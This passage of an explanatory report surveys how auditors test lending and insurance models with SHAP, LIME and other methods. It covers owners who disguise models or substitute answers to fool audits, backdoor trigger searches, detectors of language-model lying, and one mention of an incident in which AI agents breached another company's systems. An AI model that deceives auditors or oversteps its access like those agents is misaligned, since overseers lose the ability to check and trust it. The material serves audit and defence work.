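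Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that realistic cases can be expensive to collect and that owners may charge for queries. They advise auditors to limit their query rate to avoid arousing suspicion. They did not test an owner who falsifies only some of the time, a tactic other research had found hard to detect. Detecting a disguise also does not establish discrimination, since an owner might use one to protect privacy or keep others from copying the model. Kumar and Kasyap (2027) report in *Crushing the Evidence* that researchers have since evaded this detector.

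### Using realistic inputs or past decisions

Other defences try to avoid unrealistic inputs from the start, as ManifoldShap does. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three that reduced the deception Slack and colleagues had demonstrated:

- Neighborhood SHAP (2021) compares each person with a local reference group. Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether the results keep SHAP's usual properties.
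- CLIME (2022), a variant of LIME, follows constraints on the inputs. A domain expert has to write these by hand, and the data must be discrete.
- EMaP (2022) chooses alterations that better preserve the shape of the data.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, use no artificial inputs at all. They fit a single simple model to decisions that the audited model has already made:

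$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(G + \sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j)\Bigr)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the recorded decision, $J$ is the set of visible features, $G$ is a constant, and $F$ turns the sum into a probability. During training, the method hides a different random selection of features at each step, so each $f_j$ has to improve the prediction no matter which other features are visible. For a particular applicant, $f_j(x_j)$ is the importance of feature $j$, meaning how much learning its value should change a prediction of the decision.

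Rawal and colleagues ran ten tests with disguised models on the same three data sets. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89 per cent of explanations in every test, and in every explanation in six of the tests. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5 per cent of explanations in every test but one, and in that test they ranked a misleading feature first more often than the sensitive one.

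These models based their decisions on a single feature, which is the easiest case for a method that adds up separate effects. Suppose a lender approves only men in one postcode and only women in another, with equal numbers of men and women in each. Neither sex nor postcode predicts approval on its own, so Rule of Thumb would give both an importance of zero.

Like conditional Shapley values, Rule of Thumb can credit a feature that the model ignores. The auditor must also be sure that the owner has supplied genuine and complete records.

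Rawal and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the method under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act. That article gives regulators access to a high-risk system's training, validation and testing data, but normally not the right to send the system new inputs.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME attribution by its SHAP attribution. When they repeated the COMPAS experiment with increasingly effective disguises, LIME kept working for longer but then failed abruptly, while SHAP began to fail earlier and declined gradually. The product kept working for about as long as LIME and then declined more gradually. But Chauhan and colleagues only tested disguises designed for LIME or SHAP separately, not for the product, and they did not check how well the product explains ordinary models.

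Multiplying SHAP and LIME attributions can also make a sensitive feature look unimportant when only one of the methods fails. Suppose SHAP gives race an attribution of 0.30, but a disguise has lowered its LIME attribution to 0.01. The product is 0.003, the same as for a harmless feature that gets 0.01 from SHAP and 0.30 from LIME. An auditor would do better to keep the two rankings separate and investigate a suspect feature that ranks high in either.

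### Proving which model produced the explanation

A dishonest owner could also use one model for customers' decisions and another for explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses two cryptographic tools to prevent this while keeping the model confidential. The first, a commitment, is a string computed from the model's weights that ties the owner to those weights without revealing them. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that the owner carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs.

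1. The owner commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends a case and another random number. LIME's altered versions depend on the sum of the two numbers, so neither side can choose them.
3. The owner returns the decision, a LIME explanation and a proof. The proof covers the altered versions, their weights in the regression, the model's outputs and the regression itself. Proving that the regression's solution is close to the best possible one takes less work than solving the regression inside the proof.
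4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues tested this on three data sets, using small neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six trees. For the networks, with 300 altered versions per explanation, the proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that explains the nearest point where the decision changes took nearly five minutes. Converting the networks to a format suitable for proofs reduced their accuracy by about 1 per cent.

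A valid proof shows that the owner ran LIME correctly, but not that the explanation is stable. In the earlier sickness-score example, each coefficient would still have a standard deviation of about 0.2 with 300 altered versions. ExpProof also has no version for SHAP.

It also cannot stop an owner from committing to a model that was trained to give innocuous explanations, as Yadav, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. Preventing that would require a proof of how the owner trained the model, which they leave to other research. The commitment can still help an auditor who tests the model in other ways. If customers' decisions also come with proofs, the auditor can be sure that the same model makes those decisions.

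## What have attributions shown in audits of deployed models?

Surveys show that many financial firms run SHAP on their own models, but not what SHAP revealed. Better evidence comes from a 2023 study of credit models trained on real borrowers' records. The researchers and some of the participating companies built these models for the study and weren't trying to get them past an auditor, so the results show what attributions can do under favourable conditions. An auditor should expect attributions to reveal less when the model's owner wants to conceal something.

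### How many firms use SHAP and LIME?

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 of the UK financial firms they regulate. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 per cent were using AI, and that 81 per cent of those used some method to explain it. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's features, at 72 per cent, and SHAP, at 64 per cent.

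The SHAP figure represents fewer than 60 firms. It counts firms rather than models, and the large UK banks in the survey had a median of 39 AI uses each, so a bank that ran SHAP on one fraud detector and never on its lending models could still count as a user.

SHAP suited the models these firms used. Gradient boosting, which usually builds tree ensembles, accounted for 32 per cent of all reported uses of AI, and TreeSHAP can explain these ensembles quickly. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, accounted for 10 per cent.

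The mix of AI systems that firms use has since changed. The Bank of England's next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 responding firms now use AI, although the regulators warn that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years. Generative AI makes up 56 per cent of the reported systems, whereas foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up only 17 per cent of uses in 2024. Shapley values for a long prompt can take thousands of model runs, so the 64 per cent from 2024 is a poor guide to how firms explain most of their systems today. It may still hold for lending and pricing models that use tabular data.

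Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers' share of the systems firms rate as having the highest impact rose from 35 per cent in 2024 to 53 per cent in 2026. Only 24 per cent of respondents said they had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems built in-house. To make up for this, 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

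A lender that runs a supplier's model may have neither the file that TreeSHAP needs nor enough queries for KernelSHAP or LIME. If it accepts attributions from the supplier instead, it relies on a company that wants to keep selling the model. The lender may pass those attributions on to its regulator in good faith without knowing how the supplier chose the background data.

More firms have AI policies than regularly check their AI systems. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews.

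### A test on real credit records

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested how well explanation tools work on credit models. They worked with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation. JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth helped fund the project. A credit bureau supplied records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of US consumers.

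The researchers trained four models on these records: a logistic regression, a small neural network that used only a few features, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network that used hundreds of features. Seven companies that sell AI tools or services then explained the same models: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Four of the companies also contributed their own models. The researchers ran open-source tools for comparison.

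Each of the three tasks corresponded to something US lenders have to do.

| Task | What the tool had to find | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a refusal | The features behind one applicant's refusal | See whether applicants with similar credit characteristics were also likely to be refused, and whether improving those features lowered the predicted risk of default |
| Explain a gap between groups | The features behind the gap | Give both groups the same distribution of those features and see how far the gap narrowed |
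| Manage the risk of model failure | The features behind the model's overall behaviour | See how much of the change in its predictions those features explained on data from another period |

The researchers didn't know the true drivers of each decision, so they compared the features each tool named with two other sets, one chosen at random and one closely correlated with the named features. If a tool had found real drivers, changing the features it named should affect the output more than changing either comparison set.

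The correlated features make this a hard test. Conditional Shapley values, for instance, can credit a feature that the model ignores. Changing that feature would not change the output, so a tool that flagged it would do worse than one that flagged a correlated feature the model uses.

In all three tasks, some tools beat both comparisons, while others did no better than correlated or even random features. No tool was best at everything. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models, so the choice of tool matters more for a lender using a large neural network than for one using a logistic regression.

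Blattner and Spiess report their main findings for feature-based tools as a group. They didn't set out to name the best and worst products, so their study isn't a general pass or fail for SHAP or LIME. They stress that the user has to choose both a method, such as SHAP, LIME or permutation importance, and the details of how to run it. An auditor who knows only that a lender "uses SHAP" can't tell whether the lender's explanations would have done better than random features.

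An auditor can run the same kind of check. Suppose a tool identifies three features as the reasons for a group of refusals, and improving them lowers the average predicted risk of default from 30 to 22 per cent. If improving three closely correlated features lowers it only to 27 per cent, and improving three random ones only to 29 per cent, the identified features clearly matter. But three features the auditor did not test might lower it to 18 per cent. Blattner and Spiess acknowledge that they cannot confirm that the features a tool identified were the most important ones.

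### How far the tools agreed

The more accurate tools mostly identified the same drivers, while the less accurate ones were more likely to give inconsistent results. But on the complex models, even accurate tools often gave different results at first. For example, a logistic regression might have one column for past mortgage delinquency, where a complex model has separate columns for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. One tool could identify the 30-day column and another the 60-day column, although both had found the same problem.

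Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers accounted for correlations and grouped related columns. This supports the earlier advice to add up the attributions of one-hot columns and report totals for correlated groups. An auditor should therefore be slow to treat a disagreement between two tools as a sign of manipulation, but should look more closely if it remains after grouping.

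Agreement between tools is also limited evidence. If two tools both fill in absent features with the marginal method, and the model behaves oddly on the resulting composite inputs, both can attribute its behaviour to the same wrong feature.

### Finding the source of a gap does not close it

Some tools identified features that accounted for a large part of the gaps between groups. Lenders have traditionally dropped or transformed such features. When Blattner and Spiess dropped a few of them, as the companies recommended, fairness did not improve significantly and the models' predictions became significantly less accurate.

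The earlier census experiments suggest why this happens. When a model stopped responding to sex, proxies for sex took over most of sex's share of the gap. Credit records with hundreds of correlated columns contain many more possible substitutes.

Automated methods that search for a fairer model did better. One trains a model for accuracy and fairness together, and another, adversarial debiasing, trains it against a second model. Blattner and Spiess suggest these methods work better because they consider more features and account for fairness from the start of development. Deleting the columns behind a gap may therefore not close it, so an auditor should measure the gap again after any change.

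### From the test to a working model

The models in the study were simpler than those lenders use, and their builders had tested and revised them much less. The credit bureau also required the researchers to mask the feature names, so the companies had only basic descriptions of the columns. This would have made proxies harder to recognise. An auditor with full names and local knowledge might do better than the study suggests.

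The study provides less evidence about backdoors, because the tools were designed to find features that explained a large part of a model's behaviour, and a backdoor affects hardly any cases. Blattner and Spiess conclude, with medium confidence, that a short list of key drivers can leave out how a model behaves in unusual situations. A tool could therefore pass every test in the study and still miss a rule that approves anyone who asks for exactly $7,413.

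In 2023 they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial and open-source tools in the context of consumer lending rules. Lenders had been considering such tools for years by then, but outsiders had little evidence for judging a lender's choice of tool.

### Who carries out the audit

The UK surveys mainly describe owners who check their own models. These owners can have access to the model's file, the training data and the staff who built it, which makes accurate attributions easier to obtain. They can also keep the results private. For example, a bank that uses SHAP and discovers that its model relies on a proxy for race can retrain the model without telling anyone.

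A hired assessor may get nearly the same access, and the seven companies in the credit study worked under similar conditions. But the companies' hosts wanted the tools to find real drivers, whereas a lender that pays for an assessment may prefer a clean report. An assessor can also lack the necessary access. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note that some jurisdictions require independent third-party validation, but that suppliers may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or was trained.

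Outside auditors usually see only a model's decisions. Huang and Hooker, for example, audited Illinois car insurers using quoted premiums. They didn't have the pricing models, so they used regressions instead of attributions. With the models, they could have used marginal attributions to show which inputs each insurer's model used. They would still have needed to compare areas of similar risk, because that comparison made the higher prices in minority zip codes suspicious.

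The number of public cases in which SHAP exposed a backdoor or deliberate concealment in a working model is therefore a poor measure of how well SHAP does this. Suppose ten audited models contain something their owners have hidden, attributions expose it half the time, and one discovery in twenty becomes public. The chance of seeing no public case at all is

$$(1 - 0.5 \times 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

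If attributions never exposed anything, the chance of finding no public cases would be 1. An absence of public cases would therefore hardly distinguish a method that detects half of all concealment from one that detects none. There could also be no public cases because few owners hide anything, or because auditors who notice a strange attribution then query the model and publish only the query results. A single public success would prove that SHAP can work on a deployed model, but it would not show how often SHAP fails.

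### What regulators ask for

Blattner and Spiess wrote in 2023 that US lenders had to tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit or charging them more. These adverse-action notices create a demand for attributions, but US law had not generally set a minimum level of transparency for machine-learning models. People still disagreed about when a lender could produce a compliant notice for a decision based on such a model.

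An attribution is only a lender's first step towards a notice, because someone must still translate columns into reasons an applicant can understand. The study could not test that translation because the feature names were masked. A correct notice can also be of little use to an auditor. It lists the main reasons for one person's refusal, so it could accurately include income and debt but omit a postcode that ranked fifth for that applicant and matters across thousands of others.

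In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that the AI Act has provisions similar to Singapore's principles for financial firms, which call for ways to ask about an AI-driven decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed. These rights help a person learn about and challenge the decision in their own case, but they would need other people's cases to show a pattern.

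Financial supervisors have been more specific about SHAP and LIME. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that their explanations may not match how the model decided, can change drastically after small changes in the data, and may not hold for a wider population. No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading one can look plausible. The paper gives its authors' own views and is not binding, but it is written for regulators.

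They also describe 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which accepts Shapley values and LIME with conditions. An insurer could be allowed to use a complex system only if it also uses such tools and recognises their limits. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, the insurer could consider a simpler model. Under the guidance, auditors and supervisors should get more technical detail than policyholders.

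One of the guidance's examples shows why they need it. An insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. Suppose these are shares of the total size of the attributions, ignoring their signs, and the average premium is £500.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving history | +£80 | +£80 |
| Vehicle type | +£60 | +£60 |
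| Location | +£40 | −£40 |
| Everything else | +£20 | +£20 |
| Premium | £700 | £620 |
| Stated impact of location | 20% | 20% |

Both customers would get the same explanation, although location raised one premium and lowered the other. An auditor looking for a proxy needs the signed amounts and the comparison group, because the percentages would not show a pattern of increases in minority areas.

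National rules on managing model risk contain less about explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines from five countries and found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly, although many implied it by requiring firms to understand and validate their models. The guidelines differed most clearly on third-party models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates told firms to treat such a model as unfit for purpose if they did not fully understand it. US guidance allowed banks to rely more on comparison with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the outputs. Japan's allowed validation based on the best available information.

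In the UK, firms work under general principles for model risk. The Bank of England (2026) reported that most participants in roundtables on AI did not yet see a need for detailed rules specific to AI. The general principles let firms choose an explanation method and its settings, so a supervisor who receives attributions still has to ask how the firm produced them.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators may have to accept some models that are hard to explain if they perform better and firms manage the risks. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest restricting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or setting a minimum for the result. A minimum limits the damage that a model nobody can fully explain can do to the bank's solvency, but it does not help an applicant whom the model refuses because of race.

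## Which other tests find hidden behaviour, and what access do they need?

An auditor who suspects that a lender refuses people because of race can start with tests other than attributions. These examine the lender's past decisions, the model's responses to chosen inputs, or the model's internals. Each test misses some kinds of hidden behaviour, and the owner must provide different access for each.

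### Comparing real decisions

The simplest test compares approval rates between groups, which takes only a record of decisions and each person's group. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the auditor needs about

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people in each group. At a 5 per cent significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Detecting approval rates of 60 and 50 per cent therefore takes about 385 people per group. A 5-point gap (55 against 50 per cent) takes about 1,560, and a 1-point gap about 39,000.

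Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare these choices to legal rules. If the law presumes that a lender complies until an auditor shows otherwise, the significance level is the share of compliant lenders the test would wrongly accuse. A test with 80 per cent power to detect a 10-point gap would still miss one in five lenders with that gap.

The test uses only recorded decisions about real people, so the model's behaviour on composite inputs that match no applicant cannot affect the result. For the same reason, the test cannot show which feature caused a gap. In the earlier example, model $f$ used only feature A and model $g$ used only feature B, but they made the same decision for every real person, so comparing those decisions could not distinguish the two models.

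A gap may also have a legitimate explanation. According to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), an auditor would ideally compare decision rates for similarly qualified groups. If the auditor doesn't adjust for a relevant qualification, they may see discrimination where there is none, but adjusting for a proxy for group membership may hide real discrimination. In the earlier postcode example, the two groups had the same approval rate within each postcode, so adjusting for postcode would make the 60-point gap disappear.

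The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at outcomes after the decision instead. In this outcome test, if group B's borrowers repay more often than group A's, the lender may have approved only B's strongest applicants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example where the test fails. A lender approves everyone from either group with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. One group's borrowers repay 71 per cent of the time and the other's 64 per cent, because more of the first group are well above the threshold. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that the first group faced a stricter standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, that this problem can mislead in practice.

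Gaebler and Goel proved that combining the two comparisons largely solves the problem. If the lender applies the same threshold to everyone, at least one comparison won't suggest discrimination against group B. When B's applicants are better risks, more of them get loans, so approval rates don't suggest it. When they are worse risks, B's borrowers repay less often, so repayment rates don't suggest it. Both comparisons can therefore suggest discrimination against B only if B faces a higher threshold. The proof assumes that B's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the estimated chance of repayment rises, which was approximately true in the lending, education and criminal justice data they checked.

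The combined test can still miss a proxy. In the earlier example, the lender approved everyone in postcode 1, and 8 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B defaulted wherever they lived. Postcode was therefore useful to this lender only as a stand-in for group. Group B had the lower approval rate, but its borrowers also repaid less often, so the two comparisons disagree and the combined test finds too little evidence of discrimination.

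### Changing only the protected attribute

An attribute-flip test sends the model the same application twice, changing only the protected attribute. If the model is deterministic, any difference in the output proves that it uses the attribute directly. If changing race would reverse 1 per cent of decisions, testing 300 applicants, at two queries each, gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one reversal. But the test misses a model that uses postcode instead of race, because the postcode stays the same in both applications.

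*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) extends the flip to any features the auditor has listed as proxies, setting them all to the privileged group's values. Reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions selected by this method found 55 per cent of the people whose rejections the flip reversed, compared with 6 per cent when decisions were selected by group membership. This comparison favours the method because the flip also defined who had been harmed. The test misses any proxies the auditor did not list.

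Barach also tried scoring each decision by the share of total attribution that belonged to protected features. This score's AUC for identifying decisions that flipped was 0.265, below the 0.5 of random guessing. The score ignores how close an applicant is to the threshold, so it can be high for an applicant far below it whose race didn't affect the decision, and low for a borderline applicant whose race did.

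Auditors of language models often test for racial bias by changing the applicant's name, because text has no race column to flip. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) acknowledges that names can also signal age, class and region, so a difference in output may not be due to race alone. The rest of the prompt can also affect the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias when language models screened CVs in a simple setting. When the prompt included details such as a real company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. An auditor should therefore run flips with the prompts the owner uses.

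### Varying or removing a feature

For features such as income, the auditor can try a range of values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* did this to get correct answers for judging attributions. It used 20 copies of each case, with one feature spread over 10 per cent of its range in either direction. The difference between the average outputs for the upper and lower values shows which way the model responds, and the variation in output shows how strongly. This test misses a response that falls between the values tried or depends on a second feature. It can also create unrealistic applicants, so it does not fully avoid the composite-input problem.

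Retraining without a feature tests whether training can produce a similar model without it. The auditor removes the column, trains a new model and compares its accuracy and the gap between groups with the original's. This detects information that only the removed column supplies. If columns A and B are identical and the original model used A, the new model can use B instead and make the same decisions. The test will then suggest that A never mattered. Removing correlated columns together reduces this problem.

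The auditor also has to allow for random differences between training runs. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 1-point change takes about 16 models with the feature and 16 without, at the same 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. Retraining requires the owner's data and code, and the result describes the training procedure, not the model that made the decisions.

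### Searching for triggers

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the auditor needs about 30,000 random queries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If 30,000 queries reveal nothing, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the behaviour occurs less than about once in 10,000 inputs of the kind sampled. This result does not apply to other kinds of input, which may contain the trigger.

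A systematic search can find a trigger in fewer queries than random sampling. Suppose the lender accepts requests for any whole-dollar amount up to $50,000, and one exact amount triggers approval. Trying every amount takes 50,000 queries and is certain to find the trigger, while random sampling takes about 150,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the trigger also requires one particular postcode out of 1,000, an exhaustive search takes 50 million queries.

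Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are unreliable for finding backdoors because there are too many possible inputs. An auditor who has a neural network's weights can use gradients to guide the search. Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, but their files list every threshold. If the model splits the requested amount at 1,000 values, the auditor can find every output that changing the amount could produce for a given applicant by testing 1,001 amounts, one from each interval. Attribution-based backdoor detectors also need the model's internals, and they too can miss triggers.

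### Inspecting the model's internals

A model's internals can also provide evidence about proxies. To look for a language model's representation of race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on otherwise similar inputs about Black and white people and subtracted its average internal activity for one group from its average for the other. They then held the model's activity along the resulting direction at the midpoint between the groups.

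In one test, the CVs had no names but listed membership of a college alumni network. Two of the colleges were historically Black and two were predominantly white. The college affected the models' decisions, but much less after the adjustment, even though the race direction came from a separate set of inputs. This suggests that the models treated the college partly as a sign of race. Comparing outputs could not have distinguished this from a preference for certain colleges. The evidence is not conclusive, because a direction correlated with race may also carry other information. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because it gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions.

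Detectors trained on internal activity may not recognise new kinds of behaviour. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to recognise when language models were lying. With full access, the detectors' average AUC was 0.99 for the kind of lie used in training, but only 0.67 for other kinds.

### When the owner does not cooperate

Query tests assume that the model answering the auditor also makes the real decisions. An owner who controls the auditor's interface could give the auditor different answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with no other source of information cannot detect this substitution if the answers meet the fairness threshold.

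The Two-Source Audit Model (2SAM) compares the owner's answers with a second source that shows how the system treats ordinary users, such as its public website. The match between the two sources can be imperfect. In a simulation, the auditor had to infer sex from first names, which worked 94.2 per cent of the time. Those errors alone would produce about seven mismatches in 127 cross-checks, so only a count above about 12 would be suspicious.

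The simulated owner's real model gave women a favourable result at 24 per cent of the rate for men. The owner altered enough answers to raise this figure above 80 per cent, a threshold that US regulators use. 2SAM detected the deception 70 per cent of the time when 127 of the 750 queries were cross-checks. Across four kinds of manipulation, the detection rate ranged from 37 to 80 per cent. The auditor must estimate the error rate of the name matching from independent data, because an owner who supplied the rate could exaggerate it to explain away the mismatches.

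Another defence is to include queries whose correct answers the auditor already knows. A formula in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) implies that if the owner alters 5 per cent of answers at random, 59 such queries give the auditor a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one alteration. This works only if the owner cannot tell which queries the auditor can check.

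*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who compares the owner's answers with labelled data. It proves that an owner who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Keeping the data private helps, but owners in the experiments could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the audit grew to 5,000 cases, the gap an owner could hide fell to zero in only one of four tests. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an owner who colludes with one of several auditors.

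An owner can also answer honestly and change the model later. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies owners who must keep the answers they gave the auditor but can change the rest. If the owner's type of model can fit any set of decisions, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much such an owner can get away with. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions the owner could change to widen the gap, namely the refused members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other. If the auditor checks $B$ people and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, an owner with an unlimited choice of models can widen the gap by at least

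$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}$$

however well the auditor chooses whom to check. For example, suppose each group has 1,000 people and the approval rates are 60 and 50 per cent. Then $N$ is 400 + 500 = 900. Checking 770 people, or 385 per group, leaves room to widen the gap by at least 13 points. That minimum assumes that every check falls on one of the 900. A representative sample of the same size would leave room for about 55 points. With 100,000 people in each group, even the best choice of 770 would leave 89.

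A sample large enough to estimate the current gap does little to prevent a larger one later. Verma and colleagues also state a larger bound for auditors whose sample must reflect the model's true gap, but it depends on feasibility conditions that they do not specify in the theorem. In their experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, owners could widen the gap much less than the worst case allows. The bounds apply to a single audit, so repeated checks on real decisions could catch a later change.

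### How much access does an audit need?

| Access | Tests it allows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Records of decisions and group membership | Comparing approval rates; outcome tests if the records include repayment | Which feature caused a gap |
| Queries | Flips, varying a feature, random trigger searches, LIME and KernelSHAP | Rare triggers, and whether the same model makes the real decisions |
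| Model file or weights | TreeSHAP, guided trigger searches, tests on internals | Why a feature predicts the outcome |
| Training data and code | Retraining, looking for planted or biased examples | Whether the owner deployed the resulting model |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least query access, which protects the owner's trade secrets and lets an auditor reuse the same test when the owner changes the type of model. They accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access. In their 2024 paper on access, Casper and colleagues treat these limits as more serious and argue that a rigorous audit needs the model's weights and information about its training and deployment.

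Goyal and colleagues found that the access an auditor needs depends on the task. They trained neural networks to audit thousands of small classifiers and varied the number of queries and the access to internals. For estimating a gap between groups, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 in most settings, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

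The auditor's level of access mattered most for detecting whether an owner had substituted the answer to a different query. With only the final decisions, the AUC stayed at about 0.5, or chance, no matter how many queries the auditor made. On average, access to the raw score behind each decision raised the AUC by 0.08, and access to the classifier's internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. Auditors with full access still missed many substitutions.

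Time and scope can limit an audit as much as technical access can. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because it would then be an equivalent model and could replace the original. She also argues that for tabular data with meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

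One of Rudin's examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Its accuracy was similar to that of COMPAS, the commercial tool used in Florida. An auditor can see at once that the rule uses sex directly and contains no trigger, without needing background data or composite inputs.

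Simple models are also harder to change unnoticed. If an owner commits to a linear model with 20 features, the model's scores for 21 suitably chosen applicants determine every other score. In experiments, Godinot and colleagues found that audits of more flexible models were easier to manipulate.

An auditor can read a rule and still not know whether it uses a proxy. Rudin's rule, for example, doesn't show whether prior offences stand in for race. They might, because where police search one group more readily, the same conduct can produce more recorded offences. Gaebler and Goel applied their combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. Similarly, "approve everyone in postcode 1" is easy to understand, but an auditor still needs to know who lives there and whether they repay their loans.

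### Where attributions fit

Attributions are most useful after an auditor has found a gap and before they test its cause. The auditor could first compare approval rates in the lender's records, then use marginal attributions to see which columns contribute most to the difference. Flips and range queries on those columns can confirm that the model responds to them. If a column is a suspected proxy, the auditor can use group membership and repayment records to help judge whether the lender has a legitimate reason to use it.

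Using attributions to choose which features to test can save work, depending on the auditor's access. If the auditor has the file of a tree ensemble, TreeSHAP can quickly rank the features for thousands of applicants. An auditor who can only query the model may do better to test the features without computing attributions first. Trying 20 values of each of 20 features takes 400 queries per applicant, while KernelSHAP with the default settings and 100 background rows takes about 209,000. Testing every pair of features on a 20-by-20 grid takes 76,000 queries, still fewer than KernelSHAP. Testing every set of three takes more than 9 million, so attributions become a worthwhile guide when the auditor suspects that several features act together.

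A direct test can also contradict the attribution. If a column ranks high but varying it for inputs close to the applicant's doesn't change the output, the attribution may reflect the model's behaviour for very different people, or a conditional Shapley value may have credited a column the model doesn't use. Low-ranking columns need checking too, since attributions can miss a feature that matters. The auditor should always flip the protected attribute if the model receives it, and test a few other low-ranking columns chosen at random. They should run the trigger search whatever the attributions show.
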